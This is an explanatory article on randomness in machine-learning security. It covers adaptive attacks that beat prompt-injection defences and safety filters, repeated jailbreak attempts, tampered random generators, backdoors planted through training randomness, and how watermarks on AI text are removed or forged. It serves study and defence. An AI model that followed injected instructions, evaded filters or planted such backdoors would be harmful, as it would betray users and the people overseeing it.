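Randomness helps more against attackers who don't have the weights. Such an attacker may make a small change to an image, send it to the classifier, and keep the change if the score for the correct class falls. Noise in the scores causes the attacker to keep some changes that don't help and discard some that do.

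In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024) add noise inside the network, near its last layers. An attack with 10,000 queries per image reduced one undefended ImageNet classifier from 82% accuracy to zero. With the noise added, the classifier kept 69% accuracy under attack, and its accuracy on unattacked images fell by only about one percentage point.

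The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. Averaging ten answers cuts the noise by a factor of about three (the square root of ten) but takes ten times as many queries. On another classifier, accuracy was 61% after an attack with 1,000 queries, and 23% when the attacker repeated each query ten times. The noise increased the number of queries the attack needed, which matters if the service charges for queries or detects thousands of similar images. Nguyen and colleagues don't consider attackers who practise on a substitute model and so need few queries.

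Whether making an attack take more work counts as security depends partly on how security is defined. Sharad and colleagues suggest that randomized classifiers may be safe enough where attackers must produce images in real time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They are clearly right about attackers who can spend days preparing an image before uploading it.

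### The case for mixing classifiers

Game theory offers a better argument for randomness. Suppose a defender has two classifiers. For a given image, the attacker knows a change that fools each one, but no change fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker always wins. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them after receiving the image, the attacker wins half the time, even knowing both classifiers and the odds. With m classifiers, if each change fools only one and the defender is equally likely to choose any of them, the attacker's chance is 1 in m.

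This would be a public-distribution guarantee if someone could prove that no change fools two of the classifiers. For real networks, some change usually does, since attacks often transfer from one model to another. The guarantee would also cover only one try. With two classifiers, an attacker who has a 50% chance on each try has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

Even when the assumption holds, a fixed rule can do better. If no change fools more than one of three classifiers, a majority vote is always right, while a random choice fails a third of the time. With two classifiers, the defender can reject any image on which they disagree. The main advantage of choosing at random is running only one classifier per image.

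### A small chance, a thousand times

Chatbots usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so even without an added defence they can refuse a request many times and then comply. If each try has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%.

The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 tries. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 tries, the chance per try would have to be about one in 100,000.

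A developer who reports only an average success rate hasn't told users whether repeated tries of the same prompt are independent. An average of 0.5% could mean that every prompt works about once in 200 tries, or that one prompt in 200 always works and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a failed prompt is useless, but trying many different prompts works as well as in the first.

Limiting attempts helps, as it does with login codes. If a provider suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has about a 5% chance of success, but an attacker with a hundred accounts still gets 1,000 tries. Limits can't be enforced on a model whose weights are public, because attackers can try as often as they like on their own computers.

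### Secret delimiters

An AI assistant that reads emails or web pages receives their text together with the user's request. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into that text, hoping the assistant will follow them and, for example, send private files to a stranger.

A developer can put a random string, a *secret delimiter*, before and after untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything in between. If the string has 128 bits of entropy and changes with every request, the author of an email can't guess it and so can't fake the end of the quoted part. But no code enforces the delimiter the way program code checks the canaries that protect return addresses. The model receives the delimiter and the instruction as part of its input, and usually, but not always, follows the instruction.

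Let e be the probability that the model follows an injected instruction even though the markers are intact. The attacker's chance per try is then at most

2^−128 + e.

If e is 1%, the delimiter's secrecy doesn't matter in practice. An attacker with 300 independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a longer delimiter wouldn't change that.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how large e can be against a determined attacker. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack not designed for the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. They used gradients, a language model trained by trial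 and error to write attacks, an evolutionary search, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

One of the 12 defences, Spotlighting, uses delimiters to mark which text the model should trust. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. Attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

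The successful attacks were of the same types that work on models without these defences, and none required forging a delimiter. Some presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's own task, so stressing that task didn't help.

### Hidden check words

Another type of defence tests the outside text before the assistant uses it. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. The defence treats the text as safe if the detector repeats the word. Otherwise, the text has presumably diverted the detector from its task.

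An attacker who can't guess a long random word can still get past the detector with a text that lets it repeat the word and still redirects the assistant afterward. Repeating the word proves only that the detector followed one particular instruction. Nasr and colleagues found texts that passed the check in every case they tried and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

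MELON, a related defence, keeps a task secret instead of a word. It runs the assistant once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a dummy task, such as summarizing the results of the first run. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the outside text, since the user's request was missing from the second run.

An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because some injected texts happened to work only in the normal run. When the attacker knew the published method and its code, the rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore stopped about one attack in five, and only until someone worked out the design or leaked it.

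These percentages are the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeded after a search with plenty of computing power and feedback, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An ordinary attacker with a few attempts would do worse. The counts from the competition don't include the number of failed attempts. The rates also aren't comparable between defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test where they could. The rates do show that the original near-zero figures underestimate what a capable attacker can achieve.

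On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives the search may therefore still fail against people.

### Does hiding a safety classifier help?

Many AI providers run a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests or answers, and keep its weights and training data secret. This can slow attackers down, because they can't compute gradients without the weights and may not know which words or topics trigger a block.

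Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters for prompt injection. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, while the other three are versions of a known type of small language model. The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor and two of the others, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Model Armor's secrecy gave it no apparent advantage. However, the attacker received the filters' verdicts and confidence scores, which a provider can withhold.

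Withholding the scores limits each response to "blocked" or "allowed", which reveals at most one bit of information, while a detailed score can reveal many. But one bit per query can be enough for an attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on noisy image classifiers, an attack that saw only the final label lowered accuracy more than the attacks that saw scores. It cut one classifier's accuracy to 15%, while the score-based attack described above left it above 60%.

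A secret classifier is also a poor substitute for a secret key. Every answer reveals something about its behavior, and all users query the same weights. If the weights leak, the provider can't replace them as easily as a key, and retraining may leave many of the same weaknesses.

Secrecy is more useful when combined with query limits, monitoring and account suspensions, because the attacker then has to learn the classifier's weak points without being noticed. Nasr and colleagues also think filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers, but they want companies to give human testers full details of any defence in the system. A provider that tests its classifier both with and without this disclosure can measure how much protection a leak would remove.

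## When the attacker influences the random numbers

A random value can fail to provide security even if it never leaks. The computer may draw it from far fewer possibilities than its length allows, or an attacker may have tampered with how the computer draws it. In either case, the value doesn't follow the distribution that the security proof assumes, so the proof no longer applies.

### Two broken generators

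In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, removed two lines from its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because a debugging tool had flagged them. One of the lines fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. According to Debian, the only seed left was the process ID, a number from 1 to 32,767 that the system assigns to each running program. This allowed 98,301 possible output streams across three types of processor, or less than 17 bits of entropy. The fault remained until May 2008.

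An attacker could break a 2,048-bit login key from such a machine by generating every key that the faulty software could produce and trying them all, even though the key looked normal and nobody could have broken it by mathematics. Trying the 32,767 candidates for one processor type, key type and key length takes less than four minutes at 150 tries a second, the speed of the 2004 attack on Apache. Debian published lists of the weak keys so that servers could reject them. Keys for DSA, an older relative of ECDSA, were at risk even if they had been made elsewhere, because using one on an affected machine produced guessable nonces, and one guessed nonce reveals the key.

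Even a good seed didn't secure Dual EC DRBG, a generator that NIST standardized, because whoever chose its public constants could have predicted its output. Dahiya and colleagues recount that the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed for its adoption and that the company RSA made it the default in a cryptography library.

A small version with arithmetic modulo 23 shows how. The public constants are Q = 5 and P = 10. When the generator's internal state is s, it outputs Q^s and moves to the state P^s. With large numbers, an outsider can't work back from the output to s. But the designer chose P to be Q³ and remembers the 3. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷ = 17. The designer cubes this and gets 14, which is the next state, because (Q⁷)³ = (Q³)⁷ = P⁷. The designer can then compute all later output. The real generator used points on an elliptic curve and dropped 16 bits from each output,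 so the designer would have had to try up to 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits.

Cryptographers had voiced doubts about the generator by 2005. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to weaken encryption standards, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year. Nobody has published the secret number that links the two constants. If the designers had computed both constants by hashing a public phrase, nobody would have known a number linking them.

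### False certificates from bad noise

A public-distribution guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the distribution, but no longer holds if the attacker changes it. In randomized smoothing, suppose the base classifier returns class A exactly when the noise in one particular pixel is positive. Gaussian noise is positive half the time, so the correct radius is zero. If a tampered generator produces only positive noise, the classifier returns A for all 10,000 noisy copies of an image, and the program certifies a radius of 3.2σ. The theorem is still true, but the program has estimated the probability under the wrong distribution. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the noise values. Freivalds's check also fails if the cloud company supplies Alice's random bits.

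Dahiya and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each. They first replaced the Gaussian noise with other distributions. Uniform noise inflated many radii, but the classifier still correctly labelled only 128 of the 374 images it had labelled correctly before, a drop that a user would probably notice. With the absolute value of Gaussian noise, it still labelled 287 of them correctly, and the certified radius rose by more than half for 28% of the images whose label didn't change.

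The second attack changed the generator inside NumPy, a standard Python library. NumPy makes each Gaussian value from a 64-bit random integer. Eight bits pick a slice of the bell curve, one bit sets the sign, and the other 55 give the position within the slice. The attack changes only the sign bit. The strongest version makes all noise positive, and it more than doubled the radius for 18% of images.

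For one image, the certified radius grew 81-fold, but that image had almost no certificate to begin with. Since 10,000 copies can't certify a radius above 3.2σ, or 0.8, its original radius must have been below 0.01.

A milder version flips every fifth negative value, so that 60% of the noise is positive. It more than doubled the radius for 5% of images, and the largest increase was 18-fold.

NIST publishes 15 statistical tests for random bits. The simplest counts ones and zeros, and the strongest version failed it in all 1,000 runs on streams of a million bits. The milder version is harder to catch because it skews only one bit in 64, lowering the share of ones from 50% to 49.84%. A stream of 100,000 bits is then missing about 156 ones, which is no more than the usual random fluctuation. The pass rate fell sharply only on longer streams, although NIST recommends a minimum of just 100 bits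 for this test. Even at a million bits, 299 of the 1,000 streams passed.

Testing the noise works better than testing the raw bits. A thousand tests, each on only 100 noise values, were enough to expose the milder version of the attack. Dahiya and colleagues want machine learning standards to require such tests, with appropriate sample sizes.

### Weak seeds in machine-learning software

Some machine-learning software has weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without tampering. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined 13 frameworks and libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy. Keras, a popular interface for building neural networks, used the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed. Its TensorFlow version drew a seed between 1 and a billion, which is about 30 bits. JAX leaves the choice of seed to the user.

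Fixed seeds make experiments easy to repeat and are often harmless, but they are dangerous in *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that the result reveals little about any one person's data. Anyone who can compute the noise can subtract it, so the noise has to stay secret for as long as the data is sensitive. Only two of the six privacy-related libraries in the survey offered a cryptographically secure generator, and one of them, Opacus, leaves it off by default.

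TensorFlow Federated lets many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. One of its privacy methods takes its seed from the server's clock. Prabhu and colleagues point out that a participant who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only ten million microsecond values to try, or about 23 bits.

They sort attacks by what the attacker targets:

| Target | Existing weakness | Deliberate tampering | Possible damage |
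|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the seed | Constant, clock-based, narrow-range or user-chosen seeds | Controlling the seed | Accuracy, privacy, fairness |
| A library the framework uses | Insecure seeds or generators | Changing the generator, as in the attack on NumPy | The same, plus backdoors and false robustness claims |
| The framework itself | Insecure seeds or generators | Also changing the functions that use the numbers | All of these |

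Their remedy, RNGGuard, first searches a framework's code for every function that depends on random numbers. In static mode, it replaces insecure calls with properly seeded generators while the program runs. Dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on the numbers. On a small image classifier, one pass through the training data took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. With differential privacy, full testing raised the time from 55 seconds to 571. Running the tests in parallel with training and checking only every tenth sequence cut that to 108.

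The static mode seems the better choice. No statistical test can detect that an attacker knows the seed, because the numbers still look random. Each dynamic test is also weak on its own, because it uses only 100 values. If 60% of the noise values are positive, their distribution differs from the correct one by at most 0.1 on the scale of the test for continuous values, which gives a warning only above about 0.16. The test would often miss this skew, and it gives a false warning about once in every 100 tests of correctly generated noise, so a user would have to count the warnings over a whole run.

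### A backdoor in the training randomness

Better tests would catch a skewed generator, but no efficient test can detect certain kinds of tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays a company to train a classifier. The company wants to keep a *backdoor*, a secret way to change the classifier's answer on any input.

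Their main example uses *random Fourier features*, a method that classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

Each gᵢ is a random Gaussian vector, and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus or minus whole turns, which don't change its value. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81, and a shift of 3.5 changes it to −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer unless the sum was very close to zero. The trainer follows the rest of the algorithm honestly, using the client's data.

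The vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of k, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". They look like ordinary Gaussian vectors from almost any other direction. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even given all the weights, the training data and the random values. The proof assumes that finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices is hard. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 works on structured lattices, so it doesn't refute this assumption.

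Like the designer of Dual EC, the trainer draws numbers that look random to everyone who lacks a secret. That secret can also leak. Anyone who sees an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the secret, k, and then expose the backdoor or use it.

The result covers only networks with a single hidden layer that training never changes, whereas most deep networks adjust all their layers during training. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, under a different assumption. They left open whether a backdoor in the starting weights would survive ordinary training.

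### How strong are these backdoors?

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. On inputs of 64 numbers, their backdoored model was 69% accurate and a clean model was 68% accurate. Adding the secret vector changed 87% of answers, or more than 99% once they forced the half-integers to be more exact. None of six statistical tests found a significant difference between the two models. However, the proof covers only sufficiently large problems, and nobody has shown that these small sizes are hard to crack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the backdoor is easy to build, but weak evidence that an expert couldn't find it.

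Adding a random false key also changed 49% of answers. An outsider who can test inputs on the model therefore needs about two tries to change an answer, so the real key gives little extra power here. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports the same weakness in theory, where an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the trainer.

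Their own backdoor lets the trainer change any input greatly while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. Outsiders provably cannot do this under standard lattice assumptions. The backdoor works on deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, provided that the later layers roughly preserve distances and the inputs are whole numbers. The trainer again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn, and can then alter any input by adding the secret vector to it.

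The backdoored and honest models have nearly the same distribution, so even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Someone with enough computing power could find such a vector, but this would not prove that the model is backdoored, since honest models contain them too.

A trainer can also tamper with the finished weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to add a faint pattern to the last layers of a trained image classifier and hide it under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label more than 93% of the time. The proof of undetectability assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard. It compares the backdoored model with the same classifier plus noise that hides no pattern, so a client who knows that the original had no added noise could still question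 why the weights changed.

### What a client can do

The simplest remedy is to prevent the trainer from choosing the random numbers. The client can supply a seed, or several parties can generate one together, as the operators of a randomness beacon do. For random Fourier features, checking that the trainer used the seed takes little computation. The first layer never changes during training, so the client can recompute it from the seed and compare it with the first layer of the delivered model. The trainer should have to commit to the code and data before seeing the seed, so that it can't tailor them to the seed.

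In an ordinary deep network, training overwrites the starting values, so the client needs a proof that the company ran the whole computation correctly from the agreed seed. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training. The spot checks described earlier take less work, but they can miss a small change. Neither proofs nor spot checks help much if the client also relies on the company to choose the training method and data, because a correct proof doesn't show that those choices were honest.

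Clients can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. They can train the network further, but this doesn't work reliably. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some cases but not in others. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build networks that such training can't change. These networks run three copies of a network and take a majority vote, so a small change to any one weight never affects the answer. A client who inspects the weights could notice the copies.

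Randomized smoothing is more dependable because its proof assumes nothing about the network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, moving the input by a distance D changes the smoothed output by at most 3.84·D/σ. The secret vector in the main experiment by Collins and colleagues has a length of about 6.3, so this bound guarantees a change below 1 only if σ is above 24. Noise that large would drown out inputs that vary by only a few units. A trainer who knows σ in advance can also plant a backdoor that uses a larger shift. The client also has to draw the noise with a trustworthy generator, or the smoothing can fail as it did on the tampered NumPy.

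*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses randomness differently to remove backdoors, but its method works only if the correct answers follow a simple rule. Suppose they are close to a linear function, with all arithmetic modulo a prime. To evaluate an input x, the client draws a random r, queries the model at x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query by itself is uniformly random, so it almost never contains the trigger, even if x does. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time for every x, including any the attacker chooses. The method extends to polynomials and some other functions, but nobody has found such a rule for recognizing photographs.

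## Watermarks that need a secret key

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in random numbers that look ordinary to everyone else. A *watermark* for AI-generated text uses a similar technique for a legitimate purpose. The provider controls the random numbers that pick the model's words so that it can recognize the model's writing later.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random. After "The soup was still", the probabilities might be 60% for "warm" and 40% for "hot". Normally the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "warm" if the number is below 0.6. To add a watermark, the provider computes the number from a secret key and the last few tokens, using a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Across many such sentences the program still picks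 "warm" about 60% of the time, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text matches them.

### Gumbel-max

In 2022 Scott Aaronson proposed a method now known as *Gumbel-max*. It gives each candidate token a keyed score r between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "warm" has probability 0.6 and score 0.5, while "hot" has probability 0.4 and score 0.9. Then

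0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.315 and 0.9^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.768,

so the program writes "hot". The exponent handicaps unlikely tokens just enough that, averaged over all keys, each token wins with its original probability.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) explains that the detector recomputes each token's score r and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). In text written without the key, each term averages 1, so the total for n tokens averages n, with a standard deviation of √n. Watermarked text contains more high scores. The word "hot" above adds −ln(0.1), or 2.3. If the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, the terms would average 1.5. After 200 tokens the total would be about 300 instead of 200, seven standard deviations too high. Where only one token is possible, the key can't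 affect the choice, so that token provides no evidence of the watermark.

### Green lists and tournaments

The *green-list* method, published in 2023, changes the probabilities themselves. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens select part of the vocabulary, say 25%, as "green". The program makes green tokens somewhat more likely before it draws. To check a text of L tokens, the detector counts the green ones and computes

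z = (green tokens − 0.25·L) / √(L × 0.25 × 0.75).

If 90 of 200 tokens are green, where chance would give about 50, z = 40/6.12, or about 6.5. Text written without the key would have that many green tokens in fewer than one in a billion cases. A 50-token passage with the same share of green tokens has a z of about half that, which is why short texts are hard to judge.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. The program hashes a secret key with the last four tokens to get a seed. The seed determines a series of functions, each of which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws candidates from the model's distribution and pairs them up. In each pair, the candidate with the higher value under the first function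 advances, with ties broken at random. The remaining candidates are paired again and compared under the second function, and so on until one token is left.

In a single match of the soup example, if "hot" has a 1 and "warm" has a 0, "hot" wins unless both candidates are "warm". Its probability therefore rises from 40% to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. With the values reversed, it falls to 0.4² = 16%. If both values are 0 or both are 1, it stays at 40%. These four cases are equally likely over all keys, so the average is (64 + 16 + 40 + 40)/4 = 40%, the original probability.

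The detector averages the 0s and 1s that the text's tokens receive. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports test averages of 0.563 for watermarked text and 0.501 for ordinary text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The later rounds added less because the earlier ones had removed much of the choice between tokens.

### Undetectability, robustness and forgery

A watermark is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish marked output from ordinary output without the key, however many samples the tester collects. The definition resembles the indistinguishability game for encryption. SynthID-Text's usual configuration has a weaker guarantee, that a single reply has the model's ordinary distribution when averaged over all keys. If a provider keeps using one key, the watermark favors the same words whenever a context recurs, and someone who collects enough replies may notice.

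A watermark is *robust* if it survives changes to the text, and a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies which changes. *Forgery* means producing text that the detector accepts although the model did not generate it. A watermark is *unforgeable* if no efficient attacker without the key has more than a negligible chance of doing this.

Removing a watermark makes the detector miss genuine output, while forging one makes it attribute something to a model that didn't produce it. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), a study of image watermarks, points out that robustness tests do not measure false attribution. That error matters more than a missed detection to someone accused on the basis of a watermark.

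### Gemini and Claude

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. In a live test with nearly 20 million replies, Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked ones.

Anthropic followed in August 2026, when the EU AI Act began to require providers to mark AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. New models carry the mark worldwide from launch, and users can't turn it off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists older models, back to Claude Opus 3. Six of these may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings.

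Google's method is public, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced an open implementation in 2024. But the key and Claude's exact settings are secret. Claude's detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations, EU civil society groups and some companies, so other people can't check a text themselves.

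A positive result shows that Claude probably processed the text, but not who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. If a person writes an essay in French and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the mark. If Claude only proofreads the essay, it changes few words and may leave too little of the mark to detect. A negative result doesn't show that a human wrote the text, since another model may have written it or someone may have rewritten Claude's version.

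Detectors also make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 human-written texts, a university that checks 50,000 human-written essays will flag about 50 of them. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) report in *Watermarks Without Verification* that OpenAI gave this kind of error as a reason for withholding its text watermark in 2024. They add that no provider has published how it calibrated its detector.

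Nemecek and colleagues tested the open version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than a change of random seed did. On code, it lowered the share of correct answers by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. The detector did little better than chance on code, where the model often has no choice of token.

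Anthropic has said that the watermark can't identify a user. The published method embeds no information about the user. However, a provider could give each customer a different key and later check which key matches a text, and nobody outside the company could tell. Users therefore have to trust the provider or rely on an independent audit of its keys.

An outsider can't easily confirm even that a model has a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) used a published test that asks the model to copy a sentence and then choose one of four words. If a watermark is active, the words just before the choice should affect which one the model picks. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a context repeats. If Claude's version counts the prompt as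 earlier text, copying the sentence from the prompt turns the watermark off at the word choice being tested.

A redesigned test found a large shift on Fable and almost none on two Claude models that were then unmarked. Under the test's planned criteria, the result was still inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some contexts more often than others. An unmarked Qwen model also showed a shift about as large as Fable's. After Anthropic marked the two other Claude models, one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's without refusing any requests. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took far more work than a single check with the key.

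### Rewriting the text

An attacker can remove a watermark without the key or any knowledge of the method by having another model paraphrase the text. With a four-token context, the detector can recognize the mark on a token only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If someone changes a random 10% of the tokens, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of these checks still work. If they change 30%, only 17% do. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the mark entirely, but a complete rewrite will.

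Milis and colleagues found that plain rephrasing removed Gumbel-max and green-list watermarks from between 70% and 95% of texts, depending on the version. Replacing 10% of the words at random removed them from between 1.5% and 34%. In *SAMark* (2026), various rewriting attacks reduced detection of SynthID-Text from over 99% to between 23% and 53%. In *VOW* (2026), none of the watermarks tested remained reliably detectable after the language model GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the texts.

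The 14% removal rate in *Vaporizer*, which seems to contradict these results, understates how often its best paraphraser would defeat a real SynthID-Text detector. The paper counted the watermark as removed only if a text's average score fell below 0.5. Ordinary text averages 0.501, so roughly half of all unmarked texts would count as still watermarked. A real detector flags a text only at a much higher score.

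### Learning the rule from the output

To forge a watermark, an attacker must know something about which words the key favours, and can learn this from the model's output. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev demonstrated this for green lists in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). Their attacker knows the watermarking method but not the key, and has no access to the detector.

The attacker counts how often each token follows a given context in replies from the marked model and in text from an ordinary model. If "grey" follows a certain context 30% of the time in marked text and 20% in ordinary text, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that "grey" is green in that context. The attack halves this ratio to get a confidence score, here 0.75, capped at 1. If the ratio is below 1, the score is zero. The attacker can forge the watermark by raising the probability of high-scoring tokens in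 another model, or remove it by lowering their probability during paraphrasing.

Collecting 30,000 replies from the watermarked model cost $42 at early 2024 prices, and about 10,000 replies worked nearly as well. Against a leading green-list method, more than 80% of forgeries were well written and triggered a detector set to flag one ordinary text in 1,000. The forgeries could include harmful text that the watermarked model would have refused to write. A standard paraphraser alone almost never removed this watermark from long texts, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time when it used the stolen watermarking rule.

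Every reply reveals a little about what the key does, and learning its effect on common phrases is enough for the attack. The attacker never finds the key itself, which could have 128 bits or more.

Making the green list depend on more of the preceding tokens spreads this leak more thinly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10,000 one-token contexts but a trillion three-token contexts, and the attacker sees most of those rarely or never. But each edit then also disturbs more of the detector's checks. Jovanović and colleagues measured both effects:

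| Context | Forgery with the stolen rule | Removal by paraphrasing alone | Removal with the stolen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| Three tokens | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

They did not test SynthID-Text. *DITTO* (2025) reports that training a model on marked output was a highly effective way to forge its watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list stealing, forgery and removal as limitations of their method.

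If the key leaks, the attacker no longer has to estimate anything. Switching to a new key protects only new text, because the detector must keep the old key to recognize older text, and the attacker can go on forging text that appears to be old. Each additional key also increases the chance that the detector will flag human writing by mistake, unless the provider raises the detection threshold.

### Accepting exactly one key

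In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) use several keys to defend against forgery. The provider picks one of r keys at random for each reply, and the detector accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. An attacker who learns from a mixture of replies tends to copy traces of several keys, which exposes the forgery.

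Suppose a forgery triggers each key's detector independently with the same probability p. It triggers exactly one with probability

r·p·(1 − p)^(r−1), which is at most (1 − 1/r)^(r−1).

With four keys the limit is 0.75³, or about 42%. Adding more keys can't lower it below 1/e, about 37%. The limit holds however many replies the attacker collects, but it is far above the negligible chance of forgery that unforgeability requires.

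In experiments, using four keys cut the success rate of one type of attack from 64–87% to 15–26%. Attackers who trained a model directly on the output succeeded only 1–6% of the time. The defence's weak point is its assumption that attackers can't sort replies by key. An attacker with labelled examples to learn from succeeded up to 65% of the time. Without labels, attackers who sorted replies by statistical patterns still succeeded up to 62% of the time against a fixed green list and up to 45% against one that depends on context.

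The method does not protect watermarks from removal, and a strong paraphraser still removed about 90% of them. It can also reject honest text, for example when a user combines paragraphs from two genuine replies. Aremu and colleagues therefore want a match with several keys to prompt a review instead of an automatic accusation.

### Can any watermark resist removal?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that strong watermarks are impossible. A watermark is *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without badly damaging the quality of the output. The proof covers every watermark, including those with a secret key, but it assumes the attacker has a way to judge whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original, and a way to make small random changes that preserve quality often enough.

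The attacker changes the text a little, keeps the change if the quality holds up, and repeats. This is a random walk through the good answers. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of these answers. So if the walk continues until its position no longer depends on where it started, it will probably end at an answer the detector doesn't flag. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A cheating student, for instance, needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

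The proof assumes that the walk can reach most good answers and that its position stops depending on its starting point reasonably fast. In tests, Zhang and colleagues replaced a few words at a time and used a model to judge quality. The average detection score for a green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations, too low to flag at a sensible threshold. Two other watermarking methods also failed, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones.

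*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions and got weaker results. Even after as many as 1,000 edits, language models could tell which of two originals a text came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77% against human ratings. The attack removed the watermark 26% of the time, but this fell to about 10% after human reviewers rejected texts whose quality had dropped.

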